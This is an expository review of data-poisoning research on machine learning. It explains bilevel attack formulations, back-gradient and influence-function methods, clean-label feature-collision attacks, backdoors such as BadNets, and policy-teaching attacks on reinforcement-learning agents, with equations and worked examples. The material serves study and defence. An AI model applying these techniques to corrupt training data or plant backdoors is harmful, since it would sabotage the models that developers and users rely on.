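# Subpopulation data poisoning and policy teaching attacks on machine learning, 2017 to 2021

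## What is data poisoning, and what can an attacker aim for?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some training examples without changing the system's code, and ordinary training then produces a faulty model. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces data poisoning to attacks in 2006 on software that wrote signatures for computer worms and in 2008 on spam filters. An attack on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, followed in 2012. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers applied the method to neural networks, learned to target a single group of inputs, and used it against agents that learn from rewards.

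### How a classifier learns, and where an attacker gets in

A road-sign classifier, for example, receives a photo and returns a probability for each of three classes: stop sign, speed-limit sign and warning sign. The output depends on the model's parameters, which are millions of numbers in a modern network, and training is the search for good values for them. The developer collects training examples, each a photo with a label, and starts from random parameters. A loss function then measures how badly the model's output fits the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeled class. For a photo labeled "stop sign", the loss is 0.11 if the model gives that class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1.

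Gradient descent lowers this loss step by step. For a small random batch of examples the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\text{batch}, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. After many passes through the data, the developer measures accuracy on a test set of photos not used in training. A model can do well on its training photos by memorizing them, so only unseen photos show whether it has learned anything about signs.

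This training loop doesn't check whether labels are correct. A stop sign photo labeled "speed limit" changes the parameters just as a correctly labeled one does, and usually by more, because its loss is high.

This matters mainly because developers mostly don't know where every example came from. OpenAI trained its 2019 language model GPT-2 on web pages whose links at least three users of the forum site Reddit had interacted with, and Google trains word-prediction models on data from Android phones. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues point out in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) that a person with a handful of Reddit accounts or phones could put their own material into either training set. Some services openly invite contributions, such as PDFRate, an online tool that looks for malware in PDF files and lets users tell it whether its verdict was right. Muñoz-González, Paudice and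 colleagues observe in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) that a malicious user could gradually degrade such a system by giving it wrong answers.

Poisoning happens at training time, whereas an evasion attack happens at test time, when the model is finished and the attacker can change only its input. In an example from *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018), a few altered pixels make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. The parameters don't change, so the model still classifies the next unaltered stop sign correctly. Poisoning changes the parameters, so the fault remains for as long as the model is in use. A poisoning attack is also harder to compute. An evasion attacker searches over versions of one picture against a fixed model, but to know what a candidate example would do, a poisoner must find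 out what model would result from training with that example in the set.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

"The attacker" can mean someone who has stolen the whole training set or someone who can upload ten photos, and a result about one may not apply to the other. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. They took this framework from earlier work on two-class problems and extended it to many classes.

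The extension adds a choice to the attacker's goal. A spam filter can be wrong about a given email in only one way, but a road-sign classifier can be wrong about a sign in several. An attacker may therefore want generic errors, where a stop sign is classified as anything except "stop", or specific errors, where it is classified as "speed limit". The consequences can be quite different, since a car that mistakes a stop sign for a warning sign may at least slow down. The framework also distinguishes attacks that seek errors on any input from those that seek them only on a chosen set, and attacks that disrupt the service for its ordinary users from those that leave it working normally while letting through something it should catch.

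An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the features that represent each input, the learning algorithm and its loss function, and the trained parameters. Few real attackers know all of these, but Muñoz-González and colleagues study this case, called perfect knowledge, because it shows the worst that can happen. An attacker with limited knowledge works with substitutes. If they know the algorithm but lack the victim's data, they collect surrogate data from a similar source. If they have the data, perhaps because it is public, but don't know the algorithm, they compute the poisoned examples against a surrogate learner they have trained and hope the effect transfers to the victim's model. Jagielski and colleagues let their attacker hold auxiliary data, which comes from the same distribution as the victim's training data but doesn't include the victim's examples. NIST calls full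 knowledge white-box, almost none black-box, and everything in between gray-box.

Capability is what the attacker can do to the data. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of examples but cannot change existing ones. Control over labels also makes a large difference. If the developer pays people to label the photos, they will catch a stop sign marked "speed limit", so the attacker needs a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned examples have labels that a human checker would accept.

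### Four goals for one road-sign classifier

Three of the four goals in this literature differ mainly in how many natural inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. An availability attack aims at all of them, so the poisoned classifier misreads signs of every kind more often. A targeted attack aims at one or a few inputs that the attacker has fixed in advance, such as one particular photo of the stop sign at one particular junction. The model should still classify other photos of stop signs correctly. Jagielski and colleagues placed the subpopulation attack between these two. It makes the model fail on one group of natural inputs, such as stop signs photographed in snow, including members of the group that the attacker has never seen. In all three cases, the model fails on ordinary pictures of unaltered signs, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the input at test time.

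A backdoor attack requires control over both training and test data, and NIST notes that it is the only kind of attack in the literature that does. The poisoned model classifies signs normally unless the photo contains a trigger, such as a sticker, so someone has to put the sticker on the sign. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought backdoors to neural networks with a detector of US traffic signs. The detector classified over 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of an unpoisoned detector's 90%. The attacker in *BadNets* was stronger than most poisoners because the victim had outsourced all of the training, which let the attacker change the training procedure as well as the data.

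To compare these attacks, Jagielski and colleagues measure two quantities. Target damage is the rise in error on the inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and collateral damage is the rise in error on all other inputs. An availability attack targets every input, so it has no collateral damage to measure. For a backdoor attack, collateral damage covers the entire natural distribution, since the attacker wants the model to fail only on photos with the trigger.

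The two measures also help explain why some attacks are easier to notice than others. An availability attack shows up immediately in test accuracy, but a backdoor doesn't, because no photo in the test set carries the sticker. A subpopulation attack may barely change overall accuracy. If snowy stop signs make up 1% of the test photos and the error on them rises by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by half a point, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. To discover the damage, the developer would have to think of measuring accuracy on snowy stop signs separately.

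Terminology varies between papers. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoors as a kind of targeted attack, whereas NIST lists targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning separately among attacks on a model's integrity, along with model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the parameters directly. When reading a paper, it is safer to check which inputs the model gets wrong than to rely on the attack's name.

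### The attack as an optimization problem

All four goals fit one mathematical form. The attacker chooses poisoned examples so as to do as well as possible by their own measure, knowing that the victim will train on the clean and the poisoned examples together:

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{F}} \; A(\hat\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

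$D$ is the clean training set and $D_p$ the set of poisoned examples, which must come from $\mathcal{F}$, the sets the attacker can make. $L$ is the victim's training loss, $\hat\theta$ the parameters that training produces, and $A$ the attacker's objective. This is a bilevel problem, because the outer problem (choose $D_p$) depends on the solution of an inner one (train the model). $D_p$ does not appear in $A$, so the attacker can influence the outcome only through the poisoned examples' effect on the victim's training.

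When the attacker's goal changes, only $A$ changes. For an availability attack with generic errors, Muñoz-González and colleagues set $A$ to the model's loss on clean validation data. For specific errors, they relabel that data with the wrong answers the attacker wants and set $A$ to minus the loss, so that the attacker wants the model to fit the false labels well. The formula changes just as little when the attacker has limited knowledge. Surrogate data replaces $D$, and the attacker uses one part of it to train a surrogate model and the other to measure the harm.

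This problem is hard to solve. Changing one poisoned photo changes the loss and therefore every step of gradient descent, and testing a candidate directly means retraining the model from the start. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves all of them efficiently. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) still states poisoning as a bilevel problem, and gives the computation needed to solve it as the reason attackers find heuristic shortcuts appealing.

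For very simple learners, one can solve the problem on paper, as Mei and Zhu show with an example. They took the number of days Lake Mendota, in the Midwest of the United States, was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data slopes downward by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. Their fictitious attacker wants to hide this trend while altering the counts as little as possible. This reverses the attacker's problem, since the attacker now fixes the result and minimizes the change, but the inner problem is still the victim fitting the line.

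The answer depends on what "as little as possible" means. If the attacker minimizes the sum of the squared changes, the optimal attack spreads over the whole century. For a slope of exactly −0.1, it takes five days off the count for 1900, adds five to the count for 2000, and makes smaller changes in between. If the attacker minimizes the sum of the absolute changes, the optimal attack alters a single year by about 172 days. This is a smaller total change than the 255 days of the spread-out attack, but anybody who looked at the data would spot it. An attack can therefore be optimal by its own measure and still be easy to spot, so a claim that an attack is "minimal" or "stealthy" should specify how the change is measured.

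### Agents that learn from rewards

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards rather than labeled examples. It acts, observes what happens, and receives a number that measures how good the result was. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives inventory management as one application. There, the state is the stock in the warehouse this morning, the action is the size of today's order, and the reward is the day's profit. The transition probabilities are the chances of each possible stock level tomorrow, given today's stock and order, and they depend on what customers buy. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

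The agent looks for the policy with the highest long-run reward. Many agents discount the future, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If each step is a day and $\gamma = 0.9$, a profit ten days away counts for about 35% of the same profit today. Other agents maximize the average reward per step without discounting, which suits tasks that go on forever.

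The bilevel form carries over almost unchanged. The attacker chooses altered rewards, altered transition probabilities or both instead of poisoned photos, and the victim looks for the best policy in the altered environment instead of minimizing a loss. As in the lake example, Rakhsha and colleagues fix the result in advance. Their attacker looks for the smallest alteration that makes a chosen target policy score better than every other deterministic policy by some margin.

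This attacker has to know the true rewards and transition probabilities, which is a strong assumption but a standard one in this literature. The attacker does not need to know the agent's learning algorithm, because any agent that reliably finds the best policy will find the one the attacker has made best.

### Teaching and poisoning

Data poisoning has a friendly counterpart called machine teaching. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines it as the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. The teacher already knows the target model but can convey it only through examples, like a geology teacher who picks out rocks to show a class.

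Zhu and colleagues give a small example of how much well-chosen training points can do. A learner must find a threshold between 0 and 1 from points labeled "below" or "above". To get within 0.001 of it, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random points, or about 10 if it can choose which points to have labeled. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two points, one just below it and one just above. This suggests that an attacker could also do a lot with few examples, but the teacher starts with an empty training set, while a poisoner usually has to counteract the clean examples already there.

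The teacher must also know how the learner fits its data. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that fits a line through the origin but shrinks its slope toward zero, as ridge regression does. To teach it a slope of 1 with one example at $x = 1$, the teacher has to set $y$ above the true value of 1 to offset the shrinkage. If the shrinkage parameter is 1, the right value is $y = 2$. A learner whose parameter is 2 would learn a slope of 2/3 from the same example. An attacker who computes poisoned examples against a surrogate learner runs the same risk, because the surrogate may differ from the victim.

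Data poisoning has the same form as machine teaching, with the attacker as the teacher and the victim as the student. Mei and Zhu made this connection for classifiers and regression, Zhu and colleagues formulate data poisoning as a special case of machine teaching, and Rakhsha and colleagues state the equivalence for their attacks on agents, which they therefore call "policy teaching". The two problems differ in the teacher's intentions and usually in what the teacher minimizes. A friendly teacher wants a short lesson, while a hostile one wants a change that nobody notices.

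Policy teaching differs from the classic form of reward shaping in that it changes which policy is best. In classic reward shaping, a designer alters the rewards to make an agent learn faster but deliberately keeps the best policy the same.

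## How are the most damaging training examples for a neural network computed?

Testing a candidate example requires retraining the victim's model, so attackers prefer gradient ascent to trial and error. They adjust the pixels of a poisoned photo in small steps to raise the model's loss on clean validation data, much as a developer adjusts the parameters to lower the training loss. It is difficult to determine which pixel changes will raise the validation loss.

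The photo affects the validation loss only through the parameters that training produces. Let $x$ be the poisoned input, whose label stays fixed, $\hat\theta$ these parameters, and $A$ the validation loss. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{dA}{dx} = \left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_\theta A(\hat\theta)$$

The last factor is easy to compute, since developers calculate the same kind of gradient at every training step. The other factor contains one number for each pair of a parameter and a pixel. Each number measures how much the parameter's value at the end of training would shift if the pixel changed slightly. For an image of 784 pixels and a network with 450,000 parameters, there are about 350 million of these numbers, and each depends on the whole course of training.

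A model with one parameter is small enough to work this out by hand. Let the model be $y = wx$ and the training loss half the sum of the squared errors. Two clean points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), lie exactly on the line with $w = 1$. The attacker adds a poisoned point $(x, -1)$ and may choose $x$. Training then ends at

$$w = \frac{5 - x}{5 + x^2}$$

At $x = 1$ this gives $w = 0.667$, with a derivative $dw/dx$ of −0.389, so increasing $x$ moves $w$ further below its correct value. If the attacker moves the point to $x = 2$, $w$ falls to 0.333 and the loss on the two clean points rises from 0.28 to 1.11. A linear estimate from the derivative at $x = 1$ gives $w = 0.278$ instead. Such estimates are accurate only for small changes in $x$, so attackers usually move the point in small steps and recompute the derivative after each one.

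### Replacing training by its end point

For a neural network nobody can write down a formula like the one for $w$. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, avoided the need for one by using only the fact that training ends at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient is zero. If the attacker shifts $x$ slightly, the parameters must shift too, by just enough to make the gradient zero again. Differentiating this condition gives

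$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial x} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L$$

$L$ is the training loss, $H$ is its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters), and $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L$ measures how much a change in $x$ changes the training gradient. This method is called implicit differentiation. In the example, $H$ is $5 + x^2 = 6$ and the mixed derivative is $2xw + 1 = 2.33$, which again gives −0.389 without differentiating the formula for $w$.

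Biggio and colleagues attack support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that leaves a wide margin on both sides. They copy a training point, flip its label, and move it along the gradient in small steps, updating the classifier after each one, until the validation loss stops rising. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with classifiers trained on 100 images to distinguish two digits. With a single mislabeled image added, the test error was 2–5%. After the attack had optimized that image's pixels, the error was 15–20% in the runs they show. The optimization also straightened the lower stroke of a poisoned 7, making it look more like a 1.

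Gradient ascent reaches a nearby local maximum, which may not be the highest. In the one-parameter example, an attacker who starts at $x = -0.5$ will stop at about −0.48, where $w$ is 1.05 and the model is almost unharmed. Biggio and colleagues found good maxima on their data, but an attacker still has to choose where to start.

Later attacks used implicit differentiation against other learners with convex losses, such as ridge regression. Any point where the gradient of a convex loss is zero is a global minimum. The losses of neural networks don't have this property, and the networks also have many more parameters. With $p$ parameters, computing and inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$. For 450,000 parameters, the Hessian has about 200 billion entries, or roughly 800 gigabytes at four bytes each.

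An attacker can avoid storing this matrix by using conjugate gradient descent, an iterative method for solving linear systems that needs only products of the Hessian with a vector. Two gradient computations at slightly different parameters approximate such a product well. The derivation still assumes that training has reached its minimum, but developers often stop training a network earlier. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that the attacker's gradient may then be too inaccurate to use.

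### Running training backward

Muñoz-González and colleagues treat training as a sequence of $T$ gradient steps, without assuming that it has finished, and differentiate through the steps from last to first. A naive version has to store the parameters at every step, which takes too much memory for a large network and a long training run. They instead use back-gradient optimization, which recomputes the earlier parameters as it moves backward through the steps. The technique comes from work on tuning training settings such as the learning rate.

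For one poisoned example, the procedure is:

1. Train the model for $T$ steps with the poisoned example in the training set, and keep only the final parameters $\theta_T$.
2. Compute the gradient of the validation loss at $\theta_T$ and call it $g$. Set a running total $s$, which has one entry per pixel, to zero.
3. For each step from $T$ back to 1, add to $s$ the effect that the poisoned example had through that step, carry $g$ back across the step, and undo the step to recover the earlier parameters:

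$$s \leftarrow s - \eta\,(\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L)\,g, \qquad g \leftarrow g - \eta\,(\nabla^2_\theta L)\,g, \qquad \theta_{t-1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

4. Move the poisoned example a little in the direction of $s$, put any pixel that has left its allowed range back inside it, and start again from step 1. Stop when the validation loss no longer rises.

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Both products in the third step need only gradient computations, so the attacker never builds the Hessian. One backward pass takes time proportional to $T$ and stores one set of parameters instead of $T$ sets. To place several poisoned examples, the attacker optimizes them one at a time and may go over the whole set more than once.

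In the one-parameter example with $x = 1$, gradient descent from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 gives $w = 0.4$, 0.56 and 0.624 after one, two and three steps. The derivative of $w$ with respect to $x$ after these steps is −0.1, −0.22 and −0.30, and it converges to −0.389. The backward pass computes −0.30 by adding −0.212 from the third step, −0.072 from the second and −0.016 from the first. Early steps contribute little because each later step multiplies their effect by 0.4. The attacker can therefore stop training after three steps and still learn that $x$ should go up.

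These figures assume that the attacker recovers the earlier values of $w$ exactly. Undoing a step of plain gradient descent requires the gradient at the earlier point, which the attacker doesn't yet know, so the published algorithm uses the gradient at the later point instead. In the example, it goes back from 0.624 to 0.598 and then to 0.557, while the true values are 0.56 and 0.4. It therefore estimates the derivative as −0.35. The error does no harm here because the sign is right, but such errors could add up over many steps in a large network.

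Muñoz-González and colleagues count gradient descent with a fixed step size among the procedures that one can reverse exactly. However, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that stochastic gradient descent, a closely related method that uses random batches, is not reversible without momentum, and that reversal causes numerical precision problems in practice. Momentum helps because the training program keeps a running average of past gradients, which records how far the last step went.

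### Spam, ransomware and handwritten digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested the attack on two security datasets. One contained 4,601 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The other contained 530 samples of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) and 549 harmless programs, described by 400 features of their behavior. The attacked models were logistic regression, an older linear classifier called Adaline, and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. Each model trained on only 100 examples, to which the attacker could add up to 20 poisoned ones. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and gave the poisoned examples wrong labels.

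On the spam data, the error of the two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. The neural network was somewhat more robust, with an error of up to 25%, but on the ransomware data it was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

In the next experiment, the attacker computed poisoned examples against one learner and used them on another. Examples computed against either linear classifier harmed the other almost as much, and harmed the neural network noticeably but less. Examples computed against the neural network did much less harm to the linear classifiers. An attacker who didn't know the victim's algorithm would therefore have done best here by using a linear classifier as the surrogate.

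The attack on MNIST with all ten digits targeted a logistic regression model trained on 1,000 images. Poisoned images making up less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the error and did far more harm than the same number of images with random wrong labels. In a targeted version, the attacker tried to make the model classify 8s as 3s. With less than 4% poisoned images, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were labeled as 3s. The error on 3s rose slightly, and the error on the other digits hardly changed.

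The last experiment is the only one that attacks a deep network, a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. Convolutional networks were the standard type for images at the time. The network trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and the attacker added ten poisoned images, just under 1% of the total. The attack raised the error only slightly, and not significantly. Under the same conditions, it raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random wrong labels raised it to 2.1%. The poisoned images also failed to transfer between the two models. Images computed against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and images computed against the convolutional network did no more harm to logistic regression than random wrong labels.

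Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of poisoned examples can significantly compromise neural networks. Their evidence is from a network with ten hidden neurons. For deep networks, they showed that one can compute poisoned examples through all layers at once, which nobody had done before, but not that these examples do much damage. They acknowledge that they did not evaluate deep networks extensively and that such networks seemed more resilient.

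### Influence functions

In the same year, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, arrived at the older gradient from a different direction. They wanted to explain a model's predictions by finding the training examples most responsible for them. For this they took up influence functions, which statisticians had used since the 1970s to find out how much a fitted model depends on a single observation. If a training example $z$ counts slightly more in the average training loss, by an extra weight $\epsilon$, the parameters change at the rate

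$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $H$ is now the Hessian of the average loss. Removing one of $n$ examples amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts the result of removal without retraining. In the one-parameter example with the poisoned point at (1, −1), it predicts that $w$ will go from 0.667 to 0.944 if the developer deletes that point. The true answer is 1. The prediction falls short because it extrapolates in a straight line from the current parameters.

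A second formula covers a change in the input of a training example. If $z$ has input $x$, the loss on a chosen test example $z_{\text{test}}$ changes with $x$ in proportion to

$$-\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

This is the implicit differentiation formula with the loss on one test example in place of the validation loss. Koh and Liang state that their attack is mathematically equivalent to that of Biggio and colleagues. Their practical contribution was to make the computation faster by solving for the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient once, using conjugate gradients or random sampling, and reusing it for every training example.

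The attack was tested on a classifier trained with 1,800 photos to separate dogs from fish, which correctly classified 591 of 600 test photos. A separate attack on each of these 591 imperceptibly altered training photos, without changing their labels, to reverse the prediction. Altering one training photo reversed the prediction for 335 of the 591, or 57%. Altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one. In another run, one altered training photo reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog.

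These are large effects for such small changes, but the setting favored the attacker. Koh and Liang trained only the final layer of a large pre-trained network. This amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, a convex problem for which the formula is reliable. The alterations were also so small that rounding the pixels to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file erases them, so an attacker would have to deliver the photos in a more precise format. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

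The formula's assumptions fail when all layers learn. Even so, in a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted effects of removing training images and the effects they measured by retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated this kind of comparison for larger networks and mostly found much weaker agreement. They took the test image with the highest loss and looked at the 40 training images with the most predicted influence on it. On MNIST, the correlation was 0.95 for a small network like Koh and Liang's and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos in ten classes, several networks had correlations above 0.6, but ResNet-50 reached only 0.46. Most correlations were lower for a test image with a typical loss.

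Width and training settings also mattered. In a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when Basu and colleagues widened the layers from 8 to 50 neurons. In another network, it fell from 0.97 to 0.51 without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They attribute the errors partly to the sharper curvature of the loss in deeper networks, which makes a straight-line extrapolation inaccurate sooner. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photos, the correlations were below 0.15, but the comparison is doubtful because retraining is a noisy standard for the effect of a single image. Two more passes of training with no image removed considerably changed the loss on one test photo. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, still called the reason for the fragility unclear.

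Basu and colleagues measured the effect of removing examples, not the success of attacks. An attacker who retrains after every change, as Koh and Liang did, can notice when a prediction was wrong. But the formula was meant to avoid retraining, and without it the attacker of a deep network may be changing pixels in a useless direction. The joint effect of many examples is even harder to predict. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, note that removing a whole group can change the parameters too much for a first-order estimate. They added second-order terms, which brought the predictions closer to the true effects in linear models.

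### Availability attacks on deep networks since 2022

The back-gradient attack had its first full-scale test five years later. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran it on the complete MNIST data, with 42,000 training images instead of 1,000 and a number of poisoned images equal to 3% of that. They compared it with an attack of their own, which did at least as much damage in far less time:

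| Victim | Accuracy without poison | Drop, back-gradient attack | Computing time | Drop, attack by Lu and colleagues | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 points | 27 hours | 2.79 points | 1.1 hours |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.37 points | 239 hours | 1.50 points | 15 hours |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 points | 2,153 hours | 1.11 points | 75 hours |

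The back-gradient attack thus needed about 90 days of computing to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. The size of the training set partly explains the gap between this result and those of 2017. When Lu and colleagues kept the share of poisoned images at 3% and increased the number of training images, the back-gradient attack became less effective. The long running time was also less apparent in the earlier experiments because their training sets were small, and an attack that optimizes poisoned images one by one takes longer the more it has to make.

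The newer attack, total gradient descent ascent, returns to the formula with the inverse Hessian and again uses conjugate gradients to avoid building the matrix. It alternates each attacker step with several training steps for the victim's model, 20 by default, instead of waiting for training to finish. Lu and colleagues optimize the parameters of a second neural network, which turns clean images and their labels into poisoned images, rather than optimizing the pixels directly. This network can produce any number of poisoned images in one pass, so a larger share of poison doesn't lengthen the attack. The labels stay the same, which makes this a clean-label attack. Before the attack begins, the second network learns to reproduce clean images. Without this preparation, its output looked different from normal digits, and the damage to the convolutional network fell from 1.11 to 0.41 points.

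On CIFAR-10, the same attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a fairly deep network, from 94.95% to 89.41%, and took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. Lu and colleagues did not run the back-gradient attack there because it would have required too much computation. Gradient matching requires less computation and makes the gradient of the poisoned examples resemble one that serves the attacker. It had been used for other goals by then, but had not been studied for availability attacks.

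Lu and colleagues' results differ from the 2017 finding that simple surrogates transferred best. In their experiments the most complex surrogate, the convolutional network, did. Poisoned digits computed against it worked on all three victims, and lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than digits made specifically for logistic regression. Digits computed against logistic regression lowered accuracy by only 0.12 points on the three-layer network and 0.27 on the convolutional network. The two studies differ in attack, data and training set size, so neither gives a general rule for choosing a surrogate.

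Random wrong labels still did little damage to networks. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabeled digits as there were clean ones, the accuracy of the two networks fell by 0.1 points or less. Some attacks are both efficient and stealthy, but they require a much stronger assumption. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), an overview of the field, notes that they apply only where the attacker controls the entire training set. Lu and colleagues consider the power to change existing training data more plausible when a data owner alters their own images to stop others from training on them.

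The attack by Engstrom and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 92% to 78% by corrupting a small fraction of the training data. It returns to differentiating through every training step, but without running the steps in reverse. The attacker saves the parameters at a few points during training, then works backward through the steps to compute the gradient, repeating short stretches of training from the nearest saved point. The gradient is exact if everything random about training, such as the order of the examples, stays fixed. The number of saved states and the number of times the attacker has to repeat training both grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

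Engstrom and colleagues found that even exact gradients were often infinite or useless for ordinary training procedures, because a tiny change in the data can lead to quite different parameters. They therefore looked for variants of the network and its training in which the outcome changes smoothly with the data. Wider layers helped, as did scaling down the network's final output and placing a normalization step before each nonlinear function instead of after it. These variants lost little accuracy, and gradient ascent on the training data worked much better with them.

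Engstrom and colleagues report that the best previous attack lowered accuracy only to 91%, so they call their improvement an order of magnitude. Lu and colleagues measured a 5.5-point drop on ResNet-18, which suggests a smaller gap, although the two figures come from different networks and training procedures. The attacker also knows the training set and the learning algorithm. An outsider cannot make the victim's network smooth, and would have to compute the poisoned examples on a smooth surrogate and hope that they transfer.

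## How can correctly labeled examples make a network misclassify one chosen input?

In a clean-label attack, the attacker can only make small changes to correctly labeled photos, chosen so that the trained network misclassifies a different target photo. An attacker who controls the labels can simply add the target photo to the training set with the wrong label, and the network memorizes it. Researchers published four clean-label attacks of this kind between 2018 and 2020, and each after the first removed a requirement of the previous one.

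The attack's success depends heavily on how the victim trains the network. In transfer learning, the victim takes a pretrained network, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains that layer on new data. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim also starts from a pretrained network but lets all layers change. In training from scratch, the victim starts with random values for all parameters.

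### Feature collision

The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws linear boundaries between the classes in this feature space. Two images that look quite different to a person can have almost the same features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this fact. The attacker chooses a target $t$, say a photo of a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class they want the fish to end up in, say a dog. The poisoned image is

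$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the features of $x$. The first term pulls the image toward the target in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to the base image, so that a labeler still sees a dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. During training, the last layer has to move its boundary to get this odd dog onto the dog side. The fish has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side as well.

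The attacker needs to know the feature extractor and its parameters, but not the training data. Shafahi and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because many developers reuse the same public networks.

Shafahi and colleagues tested transfer learning on the dog and fish photos that Koh and Liang had used for their influence-function attack. They targeted each of 1,099 test photos in turn, adding one poisoned image to 1,800 clean training images each time. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, whereas Koh and Liang had reached 57% with one altered image. Accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The task was favorable to the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image. They say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

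When all layers train, a single poisoned image fails because the early layers learn to tell it apart from the target, and its features move back among those of its own class. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at up to 30% opacity, and used many different base images. With 50 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set, about 60% of the attacks made a small network classify a bird as a dog. In another pair of classes, the attack worked on 70% of the airplanes that the network had been least sure about, and on 53% of randomly chosen ones.

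This was fine-tuning, since the network started from pretrained parameters and trained for only ten more passes. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) later tried feature collision against networks trained from scratch. It failed at every poisoning rate tested (here and below, the rate is a share of the whole training set), because the attack depends on a feature extractor that doesn't exist until the network is trained.

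### Victims that the attacker cannot inspect

Feature collision also assumes that the attacker can compute the victim's features exactly. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) objects that attack papers often make such assumptions without stating them. The paper's FAIL model describes an attacker by the features and learning algorithm they know, the training instances they have, and the features they can change, which it calls leverage. A maker of malware detectors might use a published algorithm but keep its data and some of its features secret, so neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes the attacker well.

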